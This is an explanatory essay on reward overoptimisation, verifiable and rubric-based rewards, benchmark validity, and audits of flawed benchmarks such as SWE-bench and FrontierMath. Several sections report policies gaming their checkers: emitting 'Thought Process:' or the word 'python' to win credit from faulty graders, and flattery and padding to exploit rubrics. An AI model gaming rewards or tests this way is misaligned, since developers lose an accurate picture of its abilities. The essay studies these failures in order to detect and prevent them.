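The usual defence against overoptimisation is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy. The reward model was trained on answers much like the starting policy's, so it should be most accurate near that policy. The penalty works as an auxiliary assumption in Lakatos's sense. Developers keep the central idea that a fitted score is a good target, and add that it can be trusted as long as the policy stays near the starting policy.

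In their experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At any given distance, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, but the proxy score was higher with it. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked when the penalty can work. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the reward model's error. Whether the penalty can work depends on how often the starting policy produces answers with very large errors. If the error distribution is heavy-tailed, the chance of an error falls more slowly with its size than any exponential curve does, so very large errors are far more common than in a light-tailed distribution.

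For example, suppose a policy changes only by writing answers with an error of at least t slightly more often, and these answers are no better for the user. In each row of the table, this change raises the average reward by at least 10 points.

| Original chance of an error above t | t | New chance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² (heavy tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 |
| 1/t² (heavy tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 |
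| e^(−t) (light tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 |

If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn the same average reward with almost no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, by making the answers that the model greatly overrates rarer and more extreme. Some policies therefore earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying extremely close to the starting policy, and users get nothing better than before. If the errors are light-tailed, making these answers rarer and more extreme doesn't shrink the penalty. If light-tailed errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

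Unlike many assumptions about reward models, the shape of the tail can be tested. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. The scores looked light-tailed, although those for one set of random texts were ambiguous. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. Giving the highest-scoring text as 1 per cent of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of about 13. But light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and Kwa and colleagues think errors and quality are probably not independent in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

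### Training without the penalty

Some later recipes drop the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for models that reason at length before answering, removes it on the grounds that such models have to move far from their starting point anyway. This stated reason is unrelated to heavy tails. *DAPO* also replaces the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, because policies so often exploit reward models.

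Experiments give this choice mixed support. In *APO* (2025), which trained models that handle images as well as text, the model without the penalty did better on reasoning tasks for most of training, but then declined while the penalised model kept improving. The model without the penalty was also worse on general benchmarks throughout. In *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), which concerns theorem proving, a heavier penalty stopped a decline in the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, but brought no substantial gain over the starting model. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that a policy with a small penalty drifted towards short answers that still earned the reward but sometimes contained no reasoning. The penalty evidently helps to preserve abilities that the reward doesn't measure, as well as guarding against a bad reward model.

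### Rewards from an automatic check

*DAPO*'s rule is an example of a verifiable reward. A program compares the final answer to a maths problem with an answer key, or runs the policy's code on software tests, and gives 1 for a pass and a lower score for a failure. The reward is bounded, so it avoids Kwa and colleagues' catastrophic case. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to Tülu 3's training recipe and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, which combined it with the GRPO algorithm.

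GRPO has the policy write a group of answers to each problem and compares every reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If two answers out of eight pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

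When a check is used in place of a reward model, the developer still has to assume that the check is right. Many researchers thought this assumption was safe, and one paper in the survey even called an exact match with the answer key unhackable.

### Random rewards that raised scores

If a reward teaches a model by distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, a reward assigned by coin toss should teach it nothing. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used random and other bad rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and tested it on the 500 competition problems of MATH-500.

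| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The gains mostly did not carry over to other model families. Meta's Llama models and the OLMo models improved little or got worse when trained on the random and wrong rewards. Correct rewards also had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed Qwen's score on it by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

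Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Answers with code were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for those without it. After training with the bad rewards, the share of answers containing code rose from 65 to about 90 per cent or more. This increase can't fully explain the improvement in accuracy, because at those success rates even using code in every answer would add only about 12 points.

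The first version of the paper did not settle what caused the effect, but in the 2026 revision Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which caps how much one update can change the chance of each token. If the cap is 20 per cent, a token with a 50 per cent chance can gain 10 percentage points, while one with a 1 per cent chance can gain only 0.2. Random rewards raise the chance of an answer as often as they lower it, but the cap shifts the model towards what it already tends to write.

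Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer a rival explanation, which is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. They showed models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, both rates were zero. They then trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic problems. Rewarding correct answers produced steady gains, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

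The completion test is strong evidence of contamination. The training experiment is less decisive than they claim, because long arithmetic differs from competition maths in other ways besides being new to the model. Random rewards might strengthen a habit that helps with one and not the other.

Some of the gain may also come from a low starting point. The official chat format greatly lowered the untrained model's scores, and Wu and colleagues think much of the apparent improvement was adaptation to that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

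Some other results are hard to explain by leaked tests alone. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report that random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models. The Llama result matters more, because QwQ comes from the Qwen team. They also calculate that clipping is too weak to provide a useful learning signal, and find that it mainly makes outputs more predictable. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped Llama on only two kinds of logic task, and Llama hardly ever used code for either. But *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory account, and traces the effect to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall.

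Contamination probably explains much of the gain on MATH-500, but the mechanism is still disputed. Whatever the mechanism, a higher benchmark score after training is evidence that the reward carried information only if a random reward doesn't produce the same rise. Few studies can rule out the same rise from a random reward, since Gupta and Joshi count a Qwen model in 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy.

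### How often checkers are wrong

Checkers reject some correct answers (false negatives) and accept some wrong ones (false positives). Rules that compare answers with a key mostly produce false negatives, for instance by rejecting "0.5" when the key has "1/2". In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, such rules wrongly rejected 7 to 14 per cent of correct maths answers on average, and 42 to 65 per cent in general science. An audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5 per cent were correct. Software tests more often accept wrong programs, as coding benchmarks also do. AI graders' errors are usually false positives too, and some graders have approved an answer consisting of a single colon.

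If the errors are random, their effect is easy to calculate. They multiply the learning signal by

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

On MATH-500, one study found that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, is about 0.90. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, so J is about 0.50. Learning takes longer when J is lower, but it should still go in the right direction. When researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, a Qwen model still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, against 75.9 per cent with clean rewards. Contamination may have helped, since Qwen models may have seen MATH-500 questions in earlier training. A Llama model collapsed when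 30 per cent of the rewards were reversed.

Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are much more dangerous, even if they are rare at first. In one experiment with arithmetic problems, the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a sound checker. When the checker instead accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 per cent. In another study, 94 per cent of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which its AI grader accepted as a correct answer. A checker's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to its safety during training, because the policy may find an error that hardly ever occurred in the test sample.

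Overoptimisation can also occur without a reward model or an answer key. Some developers reward a policy for agreeing with its own most common answer. In one such run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

### Rubrics in 2026

Medical advice and essays have no answer key, so developers have extended the method to them with rubrics and AI graders. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. The grader may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important.

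In one study, researchers trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader, and had three leading models recheck the grading for errors. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria for which the Qwen model had just begun to earn credit. With the weak grader, the share of these criteria for which all three models rejected the credit rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and showed no upward trend. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, only implied the required point, or made a related point instead.

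The rubric's flaws remained even with a stronger grader. When the three models compared medical answers using the rubric, they chose the policy trained with the strong grader on 85.8 per cent of requests. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they chose the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9 per cent depended on checking facts or avoiding faults. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what it should include.

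The judges were all language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once. But AI judges usually favour long answers, so that bias is unlikely to explain why these judges preferred the untrained model's shorter answers.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes flattery, self-praise and padding as typical ways to exploit rubric-based rewards. It also provides a testbed in which researchers plant a bias in the grader and test whether the policy learns to exploit it. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes one remedy that randomly leaves out some criteria at every step, so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor*'s own method repairs defects in the rubric before training starts.

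### What developers gave up and what they moved

For problems with one agreed answer, verifiable rewards remove several assumptions. The developer no longer has to assume that raters judge well, that their choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, or that a fitted score stays accurate on unfamiliar answers. She relies instead on the answer key and the checker, which people can audit one item at a time, as they did with the 226,000 rejected answers. She still has to assume that the final answer is what matters, because a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning earns full reward.

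Dropping the KL penalty meant no longer assuming that a policy close to its starting point is safe from the reward's errors. But training then relied more on the check being correct, because nothing in the objective restrains a policy that has found a flaw in the check.

A developer who uses a rubric still trusts a model's judgement of new answers, as she did with a reward model, and also trusts that the list of criteria is complete, but she can see which criterion went wrong. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers measure a checker's errors on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, and report a trusted reward beside the one used for training. Gao and colleagues made this comparison between rewards in 2022, using a gold model as the trusted one, but for open-ended answers someone still has to decide whose judgement to use as the standard.

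## From a benchmark score to a claim about ability

Developers mostly use benchmark scores to judge whether training has improved a system. A score only records how a model did on the items of one test. People who conclude from it that the model "can reason about mathematics" are assuming that the test has construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Psychologists call such an ability a construct because people can't observe it directly and have to infer it from performance.

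### Five inferences

Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish five inferences that people draw from benchmark scores and give conditions for each. These conditions are the assumptions A in their formula M(F) ∧ A → I.

| Inference | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would do about as well on new examples of the same kind | The test data are independent of the model, are independent draws from one distribution, and are numerous enough |
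| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other relevant benchmarks | Results are similar on related problems and data, and scores on one metric are informative about scores on others |
| Conceptualisation | It is this good at the task itself | The test problem describes the task, the data represent the task's classes, and the metric reflects performance |
| Predictability | No model could do much better | The models are diverse enough, the dataset is large enough, and it includes the relevant features |
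| Decision | People should act on the score in a certain way | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups, and has no harmful wider effects |

The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, so weaker ones may be enough. More ambitious claims need more conditions, and one failed condition can undermine a claim. The first three inferences can be about a model's score or its rank among other models, and the evidence for the two can differ.

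### ImageNet as a test case

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the scheme to ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in the competition that AlexNet won in 2012. They ask whether a model's error rate on ImageNet reflects its error rate at classifying images in general.

Measuring generalisation requires test images that are independent of the models. Researchers had reused the same ImageNet test images for years, so they may have settled on designs that happened to suit those images. Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by collecting new images with a procedure that imitated the original. Models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new images, but their ranking held. The drop was smaller for newer, more accurate models, which would not be expected if years of reuse had caused it. Recht and colleagues therefore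 attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of images were collected.

The size of the drop also depended on the rule for selecting images. On a version of the new test set built with a different rule, the 13 highest-ranked models lost at most one percentage point, and none moved by more than one place in the ranking. That comparison used top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among five guesses, and this probably also made the losses smaller.

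Nobody can directly test whether the images are independent draws from one distribution, but researchers can look for signs of bias in how they were collected. ImageNet's makers took photographs from web search engines, had at least ten online workers label each one, and removed those the workers disagreed on. This made the labels more accurate but probably left out photographs that are hard to recognise. Any estimate of a model's error rate therefore applies to photographs that would pass the same filter.

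There is good evidence that benchmark rankings extrapolate to new data, but poor evidence that scores do. In 2019 Kornblith and colleagues evaluated 16 models trained on ImageNet on other image collections and found that the ranking was almost unchanged. On two newer datasets, LAIONet and ImageNot, accuracy dropped sharply but rankings again stayed stable. The ImageNot study also retrained six well-known methods on the new data, and each gave roughly the same improvement as it had on ImageNet. This is evidence that the methods themselves are better, and not just the particular models trained on ImageNet. However, small distortions of the images can sharply reduce accuracy.

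Rankings also stay much the same under different metrics, but the gaps between models can change. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues relabelled the test images and allowed several correct labels for each. Among the less accurate half of the models, a one-point gain on the original labels came with a gain of about 0.86 points on the new ones. The link was weaker among the best models, so small differences between their scores on the original labels were less informative.

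Conceptualisation depends more on argument than on data. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including 90 dog breeds that its makers added to make the test harder, so it measures skill at telling dogs apart more than most users would want. About a fifth of the images have more than one plausible label, but the answer key accepts only one. The top-5 metric, which gives full credit if any of a model's five guesses matches the key, only partly corrects for this. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model gets full credit for guessing miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan. A model that guesses standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier gets none, even if the picture shows a similar dog in a street.

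Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at classifying images, but not claims about how often a model will be wrong outside that benchmark.

### Why rankings can hold when scores fall

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, offer an explanation for the stable rankings. They assume that two models agree more often than their accuracies alone would suggest. They prove that the models' accuracies on one dataset must then be roughly a linear function of their accuracies on another, unless the two datasets differ greatly. For illustration, the relationship might be

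new accuracy = 1.1 × old accuracy − 20 points

A model that scored 60 per cent on the old test would score 46 per cent on the new one, and a model that scored 90 would score 79. Both lose a lot, but the better model loses less and the order stays the same.

An extreme case shows why agreement matters. Suppose one model is right on 80 images out of 100, and a stronger one is right on the same 80 plus ten more. Harder images will lower both scores, but the weaker model can't overtake the stronger one as long as the stronger one still gets right every image that the weaker one does. If their errors were unrelated, the weaker model would be right on about eight of the ten images the stronger one got wrong, and a new test with many such images could reverse the order.

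A stable ranking is enough for a researcher choosing between two designs, but not for a hospital that wants to know how many scans a model will misread. The explanation also assumes that the models make similar errors, so a model built on quite different principles might not keep its rank.

### Low scores and decisions

Freiesleben and Zezulka illustrate predictability with the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 sociology contest. Teams used surveys of more than 4,200 American families to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as school grades and whether their household had suffered material hardship. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best of 160 models reached 0.23 for hardship and 0.19 for grades.

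The diversity of the models gives some support to the claim that such outcomes can't be predicted. But the dataset had 12,942 features, about three for every family, which makes it hard to learn which ones matter. Researchers who later interviewed 40 of the children and their families also found influences that the surveys had missed. One child, for example, had done better than predicted thanks to a strong social network outside the immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept only the narrower claim that predictions from the data typically available will probably stay poor. Anyone who concludes from low scores that a task is beyond AI likewise has to show that the models were diverse, and that the data were sufficient and covered the relevant influences.

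Decisions need separate justification because a score can be accurate and still be a bad basis for action. An energy company that uses weather models to plan its backup power, for example, might prefer a model with a slightly higher average error if it rarely misses a sudden drop in wind. Decisions can also change behaviour, as when schools start teaching to a standardised test.

### How stable language model rankings are

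Stable rankings on ImageNet don't guarantee stable rankings for language models, which learn from vast amounts of web text and are tested on many subjects. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested language models on paraphrased benchmark questions. Most models did worse on the paraphrases and very few did better, but their ranking stayed largely the same, as on ImageNet. The paper concludes that benchmarks may overestimate what models can do.

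Rankings are less stable across different tests of the same subject. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that models ranked differently on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The two rankings became much more similar when every model was first trained on the task with reinforcement learning. Rankings on GSM8K and a variant of it agreed both before and after this training. Some of the disagreement between GSM8K and MathQA therefore seems to come from how familiar each model is with the type of task. A company that plans to train the model further on its own problems would want the ranking after training, while one that will use the model unchanged would want the ranking before.

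First place can be the least stable part of a ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing as few as two Chatbot Arena votes, 0.003 per cent of the total, was enough to change the leader. In both votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a much weaker model on a programming request. Such upsets lower a model's score sharply under the Bradley–Terry model, which treats them as very unlikely. Without the two votes, that version overtook another version of GPT-4. The two versions were almost tied, so this result doesn't mean that the rest of the ranking is unreliable. Similarly, when researchers resampled the test data from the Fragile Families Challenge, the winner for predicting school grades changed more than half the time.

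Diaz-Rodriguez cites earlier studies in which small changes to a test, or to the random starting point of training, made more difference than the reported gains. The ImageNet pattern therefore holds for language models when the new questions closely resemble the old ones, but it is weaker when the tests differ or the models are nearly tied.

### One general factor

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two kinds of evidence a company needs to claim that its model is good at mathematics in particular. The first is convergent validity: models that do well on one mathematics test should also do well on others. The second is discriminant validity: scores on mathematics tests should correlate more with each other than with scores on, say, history tests.

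Researchers look for both with factor analysis, a statistical method that psychologists developed to study human intelligence. It explains scores on many tests by a few hidden factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses it to separate what tasks have in common from the noise specific to each, and describes the parallel with human testing as mathematical rather than cognitive. With one factor f, a model's score on test j is

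score on test j = Lⱼ f + eⱼ

where the loading Lⱼ is how strongly the test depends on the factor, and eⱼ is everything specific to that test. If scores are on a standard scale and every loading is 0.87, the factor accounts for about 76 per cent of the variation in scores. Any two tests then have a correlation of about 0.76, whether they cover the same subject or not.

Language models' scores come close to this. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90 per cent across five benchmarks, but used only 19 models. The usual figure for people is 40 to 60 per cent. The second study also found a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. The low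 correlation may reflect a real difference between abilities, but some of the study's correlations are based on as few as five models.

Convergent validity is therefore much easier to show than discriminant validity. A high score on a mathematics test is good evidence that a model is strong in general, but weaker evidence that it has a separate mathematical ability. The general factor could be a real ability, or it could reflect something else that raises all the scores, such as the model's size.

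### Separating ability from size

Kearns tested the second explanation on 4,395 openly available models, using their scores on 19 short tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Ordinary factor analysis produced a dominant factor that accounted for 72 per cent of the variation the tasks shared. Model size predicted about 47 per cent of the variation between models on this factor.

Kearns then proposed a model with two layers:

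ability = w × ln(size) + remainder

adjusted score = L × ability + error

The remainder allows a small, well-trained model to have more ability than its size predicts. The error term covers noise and the quirks of each task, so that one badly labelled task doesn't count as a lack of ability. The adjustment allows for guessing and for the limit at 100 per cent. Apart from some rescaling for each task, it is

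adjusted score = ln((score − guessing rate) / (1 − score))

On a true-or-false task with a guessing rate of 50 per cent, a score of 75 per cent becomes 0, 95 per cent becomes 2.2 and 99 per cent becomes 3.9. The four points from 95 to 99 per cent therefore add 1.7, compared with 2.2 for the 20 points from 75 to 95 per cent.

With this model, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variation. One mainly involved simple tasks such as counting objects, another involved tasks such as recognising sarcasm, and the smallest involved keeping track of several steps. Kearns concludes that the general factor was mostly a stand-in for size.

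That conclusion is stronger than the results support. When Kearns adjusted the scores but left size out, the factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent, almost the same as before. So the adjustment, rather than the information about size, seems to have split the dominant factor. All three new factors still depended on size. Kearns also found that removing what size predicted lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so the tasks have something else in common.

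Kearns also used the estimated abilities to predict scores on tasks left out of the analysis. The average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for predictions from size alone. The improvement over the existing method was not statistically significant, and one task accounted for about 70 per cent of it. The method is a sensible way to check whether tests measure separate abilities, but it hasn't yet established what those abilities are. Kearns acknowledges that the 19 tasks are contrived and provide little evidence about real use.

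### What benchmark papers report

Few benchmarks come with this kind of analysis. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The experts recorded what each article measured, how, and with what justification.

| What the article did | Share of articles |
|---|---|
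| Defined the ability or behaviour it measured | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8 per cent) covered contested concepts such as "harmlessness". Only about four in ten articles therefore had a definition that most people in the field would accept.

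Statistical tests matter because a higher score can be weak evidence that a model is better. Suppose one model answers 860 of 1,000 questions correctly and another answers 850. Only the first model is right on 30 questions, and only the second is right on 20. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in five.

Most articles in the review had one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same article, they agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It measured what articles reported, so a benchmark with no stated justification could still be a good test.

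Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight parts:

1. Define what the benchmark measures, including its parts and what it leaves out.
2. Measure only that, and check whether other demands, such as a strict answer format, affect the score.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. Explain the limits of any reused data.
5. Check whether models have already seen the items, and keep some items private.
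6. Report uncertainty and use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors models make.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity, and compare it with similar tests.

Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, whose makers say its school mathematics problems can probe informal reasoning. The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a wrong answer may not be a failure of reasoning. Bean and colleagues judge the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics, though models had probably seen some of the questions. They are more cautious about using it to measure logical reasoning.

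Freiesleben and Zezulka add a more demanding condition for claims about abilities such as reasoning. Researchers need a theory of what the ability is and how it relates to other abilities. They also need test items that represent the behaviour the theory links to the ability. Psychologists have worked on such theories of human abilities for decades, but it is unclear how far these apply to language models.

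### How much validation to ask for

Full validation requires writing new test items, testing people for comparison and analysing errors. Models now reach the top of many benchmarks quickly, so a test may be out of date before anyone has finished validating it. Eriksson and colleagues note that developers value benchmarks partly because they can run them cheaply and often during training. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to meet everything on their list, and ask only that benchmark makers explain what they skipped.

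Diaz-Rodriguez criticises the field's reliance on benchmarks but also sets out the case for it. Many researchers consider leaderboards imperfect but indispensable for coordinating their work. Some see machine learning as closer to engineering than to basic science, so they care mainly about whether systems perform well. They may also trust a shared benchmark more than a small experiment, which its designer could unconsciously tune to confirm a favourite idea.

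These are good reasons to use a lightly validated benchmark for choosing between methods, where only the ranking matters and mistakes are easy to correct. They are weaker reasons to use one for judging how capable or safe a single system is. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks can help decide whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and whether a high-risk system is accurate and robust enough. A ranking can't settle either question, because a model may rank first and still be unsafe, or rank second and still be dangerous.

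Developers can estimate the uncertainty of a score from answers they have already collected, at almost no extra cost, yet 84 per cent of the articles reported neither uncertainty estimates nor statistical tests.

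## How benchmarks are repaired when they fail

Uncertainty estimates show how much a score might vary by chance, but they don't reveal a wrong answer key, a software test that rejects good code, or a harness (the software around a model in a test, including its tools, memory and limits) that keeps a model from showing what it can do. In 2026, faults like these were found in four widely used tests.

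### SWE-bench

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software. It uses problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the fixes the developers wrote. The model gets a report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes its own change. Hidden tests then check whether the change solves the problem without breaking anything else. The model passes a task only if its code passes every test, so anyone who treats the score as a measure of coding ability assumes that passing the tests is the same as solving the problem.

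By 2024 OpenAI knew that many SWE-bench tasks were flawed. Some tests rejected correct fixes, some bug reports were too vague, and some tests failed only because of how the computer was set up. OpenAI had each of 1,699 tasks reviewed by three software engineers and kept 500. Scores on this repaired version, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models.

In February 2026 OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, its own repair of an earlier benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so flaws in the dataset might be causing the remaining failures. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of these tasks.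 Most often, the tests required a detail that the task description didn't mention. In one task the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution failed if its function had another name. Other tests checked features that the description left out. One task came from a code change that fixed three problems, and its tests checked all three, but the description covered only one.

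The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest honest score would be 83.6 per cent, less than three points above the best score at the time. The audit doesn't give an error rate for all 500 tasks, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. This choice also favoured faults that make scores too low, since tests that accept bad code are more likely to be among the tasks that o3 passed.

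OpenAI did find one fault that makes scores too high. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a later version of the software, which contained a detail that the task required but didn't state. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task for up to 15 turns. All of them could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the bug report for some tasks, so their training data had evidently included these.

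OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety also switched to Pro because models were nearing the ceiling of older benchmarks, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Within eight months the best pass rate on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent.

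OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, audits Pro as well and retracts the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken. Many of the faults were the same as in Verified, but this audit also found misleading instructions and weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

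The best model passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks on Pro, or 587. If the engineers are right that only 482 tasks are sound, it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so the model probably passed some of the other broken tasks by guessing an unstated requirement or by knowing the original fix.

### FrontierMath

A mathematics benchmark can avoid vague reports and badly written software tests. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced hundreds of unpublished problems that more than 60 mathematicians had written for Epoch AI, a research institute. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a very large number, and a program compares the model's answer with the key, so grading is objective if the key is right. Mathematicians reviewed every problem, and second reviews of a random sample found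 errors in about 1 in 20. At the time, no model could solve more than 2 per cent of the problems, so a wrong key hardly affected scores.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists some small repairs that Epoch made over the next year or so. In November 2025, Epoch raised the limit on text per problem tenfold because models were increasingly reaching it. In January 2026, it corrected two problems in Tier 4, the hardest group. In one, the grading program had rejected correct answers from several OpenAI models. Epoch also found a mistake in the wording of a public sample problem; several models had correctly answered the problem as written.

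A much larger repair came after a May notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People checked the flags, and Epoch released a second version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed, together 42 per cent of the original 350. That is about eight times the error rate Epoch estimated in 2024. Either the second reviewers missed most of the errors, or the problems added later were much worse.

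If every error caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 58 per cent on the old version. On the new one, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87 per cent on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88 per cent on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose but the ranking of models stayed similar, as it did when researchers collected new images for ImageNet. The errors therefore had little effect on comparisons between models, but they would have misled anyone who wanted to know how much difficult mathematics AI could do.

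Epoch AI kept the scoring rule, which gives one point for a matching answer and nothing for reasoning. It has since built another benchmark from 68 open problems, where a model has to write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This benchmark needs no answer key, but it relies on each problem having been translated into Lean correctly. An AI translated 18 of them, and Epoch warns that errors may remain.

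### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, where length is the time a human expert would need. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model can work alone.

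METR has each model attempt about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

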